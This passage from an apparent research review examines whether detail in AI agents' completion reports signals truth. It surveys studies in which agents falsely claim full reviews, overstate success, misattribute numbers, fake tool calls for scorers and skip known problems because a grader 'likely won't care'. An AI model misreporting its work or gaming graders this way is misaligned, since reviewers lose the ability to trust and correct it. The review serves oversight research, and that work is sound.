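The effects in the campus studies were much larger than 0.30. Lob and colleagues suggest this is because an alibi describes a recent, specific event, which gives a truth-teller plenty to report, and because the interviewers were friendly and encouraged the students to keep talking. An earlier analysis of alibi studies found an average difference of 0.94 standard deviations, about three times the general figure. Detail is probably less useful for judging opinions, brief answers or events from long ago.

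The communication researcher Timothy Levine, in *Cues and Cue Theories*, accepts that honest accounts contain more detail than lies on average, and puts the difference at between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. He compares relying on this difference to gambling, because someone who bets on the more detailed account will come out ahead over many bets but should have little confidence in any single one. The amount of detail also depends on how long ago the event was, how closely the person paid attention, and how good their memory is, so no fixed number of details separates honest accounts from lies.

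If true accounts are on average 0.30 standard deviations more detailed than false ones, a random true account will be more detailed than a random false one only about 58% of the time. This is a serious problem for anyone reviewing an agent's work, because a reviewer usually has to accept or reject one particular report. The 58% figure applies to agents' reports only if they resemble human testimony, and there are good reasons to think they are harder to judge.

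### Whether the reasons apply to agents

The first reason detail helps separate people's true accounts from false ones is memory. Someone who never took the number 25 bus can't remember who was on it. But an agent that skipped a step often still has most of the details needed to describe it. The request may include error messages and ticket numbers, and the files the agent opened contain the names of functions and tests. The agent that searched test files without running any tests had seen the names of real tests when it reported that they all passed.

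Some details depend on the step the agent skipped, such as how many tests passed or how long they took. But an agent that never ran the tests can still make up plausible figures. Detail in a completion report is therefore good evidence that the agent had access to the project, but much weaker evidence that it did a particular piece of work.

The second reason is that false details are no harder for a language model to produce than true ones. *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment* describes the theory that liars give less detail because they find it harder to make up a convincing account than to recall a real one. A language model writes a false file name or test count in the same way as a true one, using no more computation.

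Some experimental evidence suggests that language models can easily add detail to a story. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and a language model rewrote personal stories. The model added the features that reality monitoring associates with truth whether it was meant to make a story seem true or false, while people added them to make a story seem true and removed them to make it seem false. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025), judges using the detail rule could weakly distinguish people's true stories from invented ones, with a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. They did no better than chance once a language model had rewritten the invented stories to seem true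 to human readers.

In both studies, the model was rewriting on instruction, not reporting on its own work as an agent. An agent that hasn't been told to deceive might write differently. Still, the studies show that a language model can give a false account the kind of detail that people associate with experience.

The third reason is that liars fear being checked. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* notes that liars tend to leave out false details that someone could verify, especially when they expect verification. The students in Study 6 had this fear because the researchers told them that someone would assess whether their statements could be verified, and offered them a reward for being believed. A person caught lying to an investigator or an employer may also face serious consequences.

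An agent usually faces nothing comparable when it writes its report. Developers could create a substitute during training by checking the specifics in reports and penalising false ones. An agent trained this way might learn to leave out details it couldn't support, but a reviewer can't assume that this has happened. In the banking case, the agent that wrongly said a lien "has been released" included an eleven-digit title number, which a human liar worried about exposure would have had a reason to leave out.

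The research on people is also limited because it compares truth-tellers with people who know they are lying, whereas an agent's false claims may be mistakes. Someone who misremembers an event isn't trying to invent a story and doesn't fear exposure, so there is less reason to expect their account to lack detail. The agent in the database case may have been in a similar position, because it could describe its edit accurately and was wrong only about the effect. Even if agents behaved exactly like people, the detail rule might not catch such mistakes.

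Verschuere and colleagues say they demonstrated their rule only for statements about remembered events, made by people who were able and willing to give specifics when telling the truth. They also relied on lies that researchers had asked for, and they warn that liars with more at stake might add detail to seem credible. A language model can add detail without any special motive, because detail is a normal part of how it writes.

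### What happens when detail is cheap

A simple calculation shows why the cost of detail matters. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 60% of true accounts are detailed and 40% of false ones are. The likelihood ratio, written here as the rate among true accounts divided by the rate among false ones, is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. A reader who starts at even odds multiplies them by 1.5:

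posterior odds = 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, or a 60% chance that the account is true

Now suppose that 95% of true accounts and 95% of false ones are detailed. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the chance that a detailed account is true stays at 50%. A reader learns nothing about truth from the presence of detail, even if it is as vivid and precise as before.

The table adds two cases in between, and shows what happens for a reader who starts out 80% sure that the account is true.

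| True accounts with detail | False accounts with detail | Likelihood ratio | Chance of truth, starting from 50% | Chance of truth, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 86% |
| 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 70% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% | 1.0 | 50% | 80% |

The first row slightly overstates how well detail separates true accounts from false ones, even for human testimony. If true accounts average 0.30 standard deviations more detail than false ones, and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages, about 56% of true accounts and 44% of false ones would count as detailed. A reader who initially gave an account a 50% chance of being true would raise that to 56% after seeing that it was detailed.

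Detail is weak evidence of truth when most false accounts are also detailed. If a share *q* of false accounts are detailed, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1/*q*, because at most 100% of true accounts can be detailed. When *q* is 95%, the ratio is at most about 1.05, so detail could raise a reader's confidence that an account is true from 50% to no more than about 51%.

A lack of detail could still be informative. If true and false accounts were equally common, and 99% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones were detailed, a vague account would be five times as likely to be false as true. But distrusting vague accounts would catch only 5% of the false ones.

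Real agents may not match any row of the table. Their false reports could be somewhat vaguer than their true ones, but only measurements of agents' own reports can show how much. Research on people can't supply the ratio, because the conditions that produced it there are mostly missing for agents.

### Using detail to decide where to look

A defender of the detail rule can argue that a specific report is still better than a vague one because a reviewer can check it. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, Verschuere and colleagues made a similar argument when a referee objected that anyone who spreads lies professionally could fake detail. The researchers agreed that liars can add details, but replied that doing so is risky because each one gives an investigator something else to check.

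The reply's first point is that the risk of being checked discourages liars from adding details, which makes detail a sign of truth in people. This depends on the liar anticipating the check, so it may not apply to an agent. The second point is that details give an investigator somewhere to look, which is true regardless of who wrote the account or how much effort it took to write.

Suppose one agent reports "Everything works" and another reports "I ran the full test suite after the last edit, and all 212 tests passed." If agents write sentences like the second one equally often whether or not they are true, a reviewer has no more reason to believe the second report than the first before checking it. But the second report is much more useful, because the reviewer can search the action log for a test run after the last edit and see whether 212 tests passed.

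Suppose, using invented numbers, that the log contains a matching test run for 95% of true claims like this one and 5% of false ones. Finding the run has a likelihood ratio of 19, which raises a reviewer's confidence in the claim from 50% to 95%. Not finding it lowers that confidence from 50% to 5%. The reviewer knew what to look for because the report gave the number 212, but the evidence came from the log.

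The verifiability approach also helps show which details are worth having. A pull request number, a command and its output, or the name of a saved record should correspond to something outside the report that the reviewer can look up. A phrase such as "carefully reviewed the authentication logic" may be true, but it gives the reviewer little to check. So it makes sense to ask an agent for checkable specifics, as long as the reviewer doesn't treat them as confirmation. Asking people for such details in interviews also widens the gap between liars' and truth-tellers' accounts, but an agent could supply true or false details equally well.

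A false claim can contain accurate details, so a reviewer also has to choose the right detail to check. A useful detail is one that would be different if the claim were false. If an agent claims that all tests pass, the names of the tests would be the same whether or not they do, but the result of a run after the last edit might differ. The title number in the banking case would also have been the same, so a reviewer would have had to look for the signed release.

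## How often agent reports are false and what the false claims are about

To measure how often completion reports are false, some researchers have set agents tasks and recorded everything the agents did, while others have reviewed reports from real coding sessions. Both groups found many false reports, but the published rates range from about 20% to 80%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

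### Agents that say they read every file

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five long but feasible review jobs:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of the settings for a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a new version of a payments service (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
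- a plan for a software team's next block of work, drawn from its backlog (519 files)

The researchers tested eight commercial models, each in its own company's coding software. They also tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The instructions didn't pressure the agents to exaggerate, and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. Each commercial model could take in all of a job's files at once, so those agents didn't skip files for lack of room.

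A file counted as opened if the agent or one of its subagents read even one line of it. If any file remained unopened, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files and classified the report as admitting the gap, omitting it, or falsely claiming a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of report misleading.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent claimed a full review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. That makes 622 misleading reports, which is 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs.

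| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
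| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |

Every model left at least one file unopened in more than half of its runs. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than the less capable ones.

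Some of the false claims were very specific. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240, then reported that it had read all 240 in full and named the three folders they came from. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", when it had opened 175.

A report could mislead without containing a false statement if it left out what the agent hadn't done. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and traced 61 routes and 20 background workers. Every number was correct, so checking them would not have revealed that the agent had never opened 85 of the files. It could compile a file without reading it, because compiling runs the file through another program.

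In a different run, Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report. It said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

Most claims of a full review were false. Agents opened every file in 366 runs, so at most 366 of these claims were true, while 409 were false.

The researchers had the language model judge every incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same verdict all eight times in 91% of cases. When its verdicts differed, the difference was mostly over whether the agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap, both of which count as misleading. The judge was therefore consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

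The main limit is the choice of jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the collections of files large and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe demanding reviews of many files, and agents would probably do better on smaller jobs. Smyth and colleagues also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

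### Defects in the unread files

To find out what incomplete reviews missed, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job, such as a disabled response to a fraud alarm and a database that stored full payment card numbers. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 2% of the time when they hadn't.

| What the agent did | Planted defects it missed |
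|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 58% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. Agents that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, but their readers knew the review was incomplete. That rate is high partly because admissions were more common in the proof job, where defects were harder to find. The other rows also mix easy and hard jobs, so the 1.8 is only a rough guide.

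In 18% of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines. An agent can therefore truthfully say that it looked at every file even if its review was shallow.

### What happened when agents had to delegate

Smyth and colleagues tested whether sharing the reading among subagents would leave fewer files unread. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, they required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review in half of the runs and prohibited delegation in the other half.

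| | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 87% | 97% |
| Average share of lines read | 67% | 87% |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 runs | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 81% | 94% |

The reviews improved, but the incomplete ones were more likely to come with a misleading report. The increase was clear in the Claude models. The rate for the GPT models could hardly rise, because over 90% of their incomplete reviews already came with a misleading report.

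Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation does not improve honesty, but there were fewer misleading reports in total with delegation, which might matter more to the person who receives them. The published percentages imply 276 misleading reports in 600 runs without delegation (46%) and 183 with it (31%). The total fell because fewer reviews were incomplete, even though reports on incomplete reviews were misleading more often.

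### False claims in real coding sessions

Developers rarely ask an agent to read 519 documents, so a test built around such jobs can't measure how often everyday reports are false. Yang and colleagues studied everyday reports instead. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of real coding sessions, and took one completion report from each session that had one. After removing reports outside the study's scope, they had 435. One researcher compared each report with the records of the work that led up to it, and another checked the result.

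At least one claim was judged false or unsupported in 162 reports, or 37.24% of those checked. Claims that could not be settled did not count against a report, so the true share may be higher.

False claims tended to occur together. Of the 162 affected reports, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. Reports averaged nearly six claims that the researchers could settle, and about 21% of those claims were false or unsupported. If errors were independent and every report had the average number of claims, almost three-quarters of reports would contain an error. The actual share was about half that. A reviewer who finds one false claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of the report.

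### What agents get wrong

To learn what false claims are about, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories, and a few fell into more than one.

| Category | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% |
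| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% |

Misreported observations are errors about what the agent did, counted or saw. One agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory listing showed 10.

An agent misattributes evidence when it credits real work to the wrong place or version. In one session, an agent fixed a release process and told the developer that the fix was "already on that PR", the pull request they were discussing. That pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent made the fix.

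Faulty technical explanations are false claims about why something happened or how a tool behaves. In one case, an agent explained a missing line of output by saying that a tool called Fractor doesn't print its closing message during a dry run, which is a trial that changes nothing. The developer then showed output from a dry run that included the message.

Agents overstate success when they say that unfinished work is complete, or that work will behave in a way it doesn't. One agent had to update a pull request from a contributor's fork, the contributor's own copy of the project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main project instead of the fork, so the pull request hadn't changed.

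The tests, the merge and the push in that last case were all real. The same thing happened in many of the cases that Yang and colleagues describe:

- An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would normally load it. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the developer that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung on the next attempt.
- Two tests of a database change passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete". For tables that already had a certain kind of key, the new code stopped before it reached the step that mattered. The passing tests hadn't established that this case would work.
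- An agent updated a form and its supporting code, the program built successfully, and the agent reported "All changes are in place". The page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still worked the old way.

A reviewer looking for signs of effort would have found them in all of these sessions, but the checks that passed covered less than the agents went on to claim.

The way Yang and colleagues collected cases probably explains part of why overstated success is so common in their data, though they don't test the cause. They included only cases where a developer objected, and developers notice a broken feature more readily than a wrong count of to-do files. In a random sample of false claims, the smaller categories might make up a larger share.

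The form of the claims is another likely reason. "All changes are in place" covers every part of the job, so one missed part makes it false. Almost half of the overstated successes (110 of 235) were like this. In another 71, the agent promised behaviour that failed under some condition, and in 56 it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result. A claim such as "I edited this file" is much harder to get wrong because it covers one action the agent has just taken.

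After challenging one of these errors, developers sent a median of three more messages before the matter ended. During that exchange, the agent and its tools ran for a median of 5.6 minutes and a mean of 12.7, not counting the time developers spent reading and thinking.

### Misreporting as a share of all problems

Tang and colleagues studied false reports along with other problems that arise between developers and agents. They examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Some sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from developers who had published their chat histories. The researchers used a language model to search for problems, counting only those where a developer had objected to or corrected something. After filtering, 16,118 problems remained. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

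Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the problems. Only ignoring a developer's explicit constraint (38%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (27%) were more common. In one case a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was finished and the feature worked. The agent said it had checked everything and that all 10 parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error, because the database lacked a required column.

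Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per developer message fell, while self-reporting errors made up a growing share of those problems. False reports may still have become less frequent. In an invented example, if 1,000 messages first led to 100 problems, including 20 false reports, and later to 60 problems, including 15 false reports, the share of false reports would rise from 20% to 25% while their number fell by a quarter.

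The rise in share is also less certain than it appears, because a move towards command-line agents could account for much of it. Self-reporting errors made up 27% of problems in command-line sessions and 20% in code-editor sessions, and command-line sessions became more common later in the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed each type separately, the share still rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

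### Research agents and progress reports

Honest reporting is harder in research, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results. The test covered only one human method, so it shows that agents can overstate research results but not how often they do.

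*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested the quality of agents' research, not the honesty of their reports. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. A reader would have learned very little about whether the research had succeeded from an accurate list of the code written and experiments run.

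Agents can also understate what they have done. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents end each message with a tag naming the current stage of the task. Three recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, chose the right tag at least 74% of the time in the middle of a task, but only 48% to 64% once it was finished. Every wrong tag on a finished task named an earlier stage.

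A one-word tag isn't a completion report, though, and some models may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved, which it isn't when an agent hands the customer to a person. The models also made the opposite error, as when an agent declared a slow connection fixed at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every reporting error makes the work look better than it is.

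### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The main figures from the three large studies measure different things:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | Reviews with unopened files | 80% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | All reviews | 55% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claims of a full review | All reviews | 36% |
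| Yang and colleagues | Reports with a false or unsupported claim | Sampled reports | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | False or unsupported claims | Claims the researchers could settle | 21% |
| Tang and colleagues | Problems involving a false report | Problems that developers raised | 23% |

The first three rates come from the same set of runs, so the choice of denominator and definition can more than double the result. The last two rates are close but measure different things. The 21% is the chance that a given claim is bad. The 23% is a share of the problems in sessions and leaves out everything that went well, so it doesn't measure how often reports are false.

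The closeness of 36% and 37% is also a coincidence. Smyth and colleagues looked for one kind of false claim in jobs they had made difficult, while Yang and colleagues looked for any false claim in whatever work developers requested. Yang and colleagues would not have counted GPT-5.6 Terra's report on the 221 files if every statement in it was true, but Smyth and colleagues counted it as misleading. Studies of false success in customer service use another standard, judging success by the final state of a database.

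Both real-world samples over-represent early adopters and public code, and abandoned sessions may have left no logs. In the SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used, Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses for which the model was known. Both studies also draw on SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues found their 339 disputed claims starting from problems that Tang and colleagues had already labelled. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker support than agreement between two separate samples would be.

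Someone who needs a base rate for their own agent should start with the study closest to their work. For ordinary coding tasks, Yang and colleagues found that 37% of reports contained a false claim and 21% of claims were false. For requests to review hundreds of files, OverclaimBench found that most claims of full coverage were false. A team can get a better estimate by checking a random sample of its own reports. If 37% of 50 reports contained a false claim, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. That is wide, but the estimate would describe the team's own agent and tasks.

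## Where the false details come from

The false details in an agent's completion report often come from text the agent was working with, such as the request, its own plan, the files it opened, tool output and messages from other agents. For example, the agent may report a planned step as finished, or attach a real number to the wrong experiment.

### Planned steps reported as finished ones

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports lean towards the plan when an agent has done something else. They turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of six action types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising work (such as task lists and subagents) and other. They then measured how far the agent had departed from its plan:

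divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the plan, L is the log and |P| is the number of steps in the plan. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both the plan and the log in the same order, allowing gaps. Divergence is 0 if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, and 1 if no planned step appears in the log.

A second measure, which they call repair, compares the report (R) with the plan and the log:

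repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Repair runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

In an invented example, an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes two edits and stops without running the tests, then reports, "I updated the settings and ran the tests."

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
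| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, write, write |
| Report | write, execute |

The plan and the log share two steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Both steps in the report appear in the plan, but only one appears in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the agent had reported only the reading and editing, repair would have been 0, because the plan and the log both contain those steps.

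In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median repair score was zero and 39% of scores were positive, so reports did not generally fit the plan better than the log. But repair scores tended to rise with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that both measures put the sessions in the same order). Reports tended to fit the log better when agents followed their plans exactly, and the abandoned plan better when agents departed furthest from it.

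The reports also covered only 9.4% of the logged actions on average. Most of the omissions are unavoidable because reports are much shorter than logs, but they mean that a reader rarely sees steps that weren't in the plan.

These measures are coarse. Each report makes so few claims that the repair score can take only a few values. Sorting actions into only six types also hides important differences. For example, when an agent searched the test files instead of running the tests, its search commands counted as "execute", the same type as a real test run, so its false claim that all tests passed would not have raised its repair score.

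Part of the correlation may also arise simply because both measures depend on the log. If an agent only reads files, its log will poorly match both a plan to edit them and a report of having edited them. Divergence and repair would then both be high, even if the agent never looked back at the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences and found almost the same relationship, but that adjustment doesn't account for how varied the actions are, which can differ greatly between logs of equal length.

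The results also cover only sessions where the agent stated a plan, less than half of the collection. They don't show why reports differ from what the agent did. The researchers suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that agents may use the plan as a starting point when they summarise their work.

Agents can also describe what they expected to find. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single mathematical proof with a planted error. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, so its report showed a valid argument. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

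### Success criteria repeated as results

A request often describes a successful result, which gives the agent wording it can copy into its report. The banking agent that reported that a lien had been released was repeating what it had asked another team to do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes how training can encourage a similar habit.

The Qwen Team, an AI developer, trained a language model to simulate the software that agents use. The simulator takes an agent's command and predicts what a real terminal, website or phone would show next. During training, an LLM judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps.

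The simulator began adding reassurances to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both habits raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. Reinforcement learning can produce such habits through trial and error, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, including a phrase that earns higher marks from the judge.

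The team made three changes to counter this:

- For some of the training data, a program marked each prediction right or wrong, and wording couldn't influence that mark. It had a weight of one part in ten in the combined reward.
- The judge looked for an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed, so added praise earned nothing there.
- The software passed only the prediction itself to the judge, which kept out any self-praise in the simulator's reasoning.

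The simulator was predicting the output of other software, not reporting on its own work, so this is only an analogy for completion reports. But it shows that a judge can reward wording that signals success whether or not the work succeeded. An agent already has that wording if its user listed the success criteria.

### Real details in the wrong place

A false report can rest on an accurate observation. In one test, a browser agent running on the model Llama-3.3-70B had to log in to a practice website, which showed a "Logout" link to logged-in users. The agent submitted a username and password and correctly noted that the Logout link was a sign of success, but then it clicked the link and logged itself out. The page now showed a "Login" link, and the agent reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

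The Login link was on the page, so a reviewer who checked only for the link would have confirmed the detail, even though it was evidence against the agent's conclusion.

The agent wrongly reported success in 34 of 89 attempts at this task, although the rate varied from 10% to 60% between sessions. An agent running on another model, Mistral Small, saw the same Logout link and stopped there. The Logout link had been the first on the page, and after the tester added three links above it, none of 26 attempts failed. The link's position seems to have contributed to the extra click, but it doesn't explain why the agent treated a Login link as proof. Only one person ran this test, and nobody can repeat it with the same service because the provider has withdrawn the model.

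An agent's paper can also misreport what its code did. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific studies. An LLM judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The most common problem was a mismatch between a paper and its code, which the judge found in 52% of the checks for it. For example, one paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. The judge rarely found overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code (1% of checks).

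To find out where unsupported numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that weren't results and traced 158 to the right source. Of the remaining 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files as something else, and six didn't appear at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but attributed to the wrong source. The table gives examples.

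| What the paper reported | What the number was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| An accuracy score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the baseline method |
| An average error over three runs | The error from a single run |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

Some of these matches may be coincidences. The researchers also slightly altered numbers from the papers to create values that were certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files, so an invented number would often have a match too. The score of 0.9992 probably came from the baseline, because it measured the same quantity, but the timer may have been unrelated to the overhead multiplier. The 81% is therefore better evidence of how often unsupported numbers have a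 match than of how often agents copied them from the wrong place.

Searching the files for a number is therefore a very weak check. A search found every supported number, but it also found between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones. A supported number is at most about 1.15 times as likely to produce a match as an unsupported one.

Checking the label attached to a number worked much better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were supported. But it didn't certify about half of the supported numbers, so a missing certificate was poor evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised almost all of the supported numbers, but also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that had the wrong source.

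### Claims passed on from subagents

An agent that delegates work may see only a subagent's summary of it. If the agent copies that summary without checking it, any mistakes reach the user, and a guess may turn into a statement of fact along the way, as happened with the silent audio.

Internal reports and early measurements suggested that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Before publishing the card, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with internal records. The review found that the draft had left out Opus 5's behaviour when it directs other agents. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said that it planned to study such settings in future.

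In the delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues, requiring agents to use subagents changed how their reports misled. The published percentages imply that false claims of a full review fell from 207 to 98 in 600 runs, while reports that left out the gap rose from 69 to 85. Perhaps the main agents often lacked information about which files their subagents had skipped, and didn't request it. The experiment can't confirm this, because it combined what the main agent and its subagents had read and didn't trace each claim to its source.

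### Training that rewards the appearance of success

An agent could draw on all this text and still say which steps it hadn't finished. One explanation for why it doesn't is specification gaming, in which a model learns to do what its developers reward instead of what they intended. If a grader can't tell finished work from a convincing false report of it, training rewards both.

Research on this problem began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of the work. In its main example, an assistant tries to install software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no error can't tell whether the installation failed.

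Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 10 points and a failed one is worth 0. A person who sees an error rates it 0. A person who sees no error thinks there is an 80% chance it worked, and rates it 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hiding the error after a failure therefore raises the rating from 0 to 8, although the installation is still worth 0.

Lang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that learns to maximise such ratings and falls short of the best possible behaviour must have at least one of two faults:

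- Deceptive inflation means making the work look better than it is, as in the hidden error.
- Overjustification means sacrificing some real value to make a good impression. In one of their examples, the assistant clutters its output with overly long logs.

Overjustification could explain why an agent writes more detail than a reader needs, even when all of it is true. But the proof doesn't directly cover completion reports, because it assumes the person sees only evidence of what happened and gets no account from the agent. An agent that can also describe its own work has another way to influence the rating.

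Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed a similar effect. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before RLHF. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

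The models had learned to tailor their answers to the checks people made. On the reading task, they defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. In a pilot study for the programming task, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests. It learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were partly wrong. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training rewards had the same weaknesses as human judges, so the models could score higher without being right more often. These models were far weaker than today's agents, so the experiment shows that this process can happen, but not how much it contributes to the false details in current reports.

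More recent models also provide some evidence. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, a model it released in 2025, to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. They also describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Some of the agents expected a scorer to read the records of their actions. The evaluator METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Agents that fake records for a scorer are trying to score well, not just misremembering their work.

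Anthropic looked for similar behaviour inside Claude Opus 5, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one task, the model had to audit expenses, and the instructions didn't mention grading. The model found that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count the receipt twice. Its visible reasoning included a plan to add both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced descriptions such as "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without noting the overlap.

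In other cases, the descriptions suggested that the model represented facts as fabricated while it was inventing them. These cases don't show how common the behaviour is, because Anthropic mostly analysed an early version of the model and chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged. The descriptions could also be wrong, since they are one model's interpretation of another's activity.

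### Training that never separated doing from reporting

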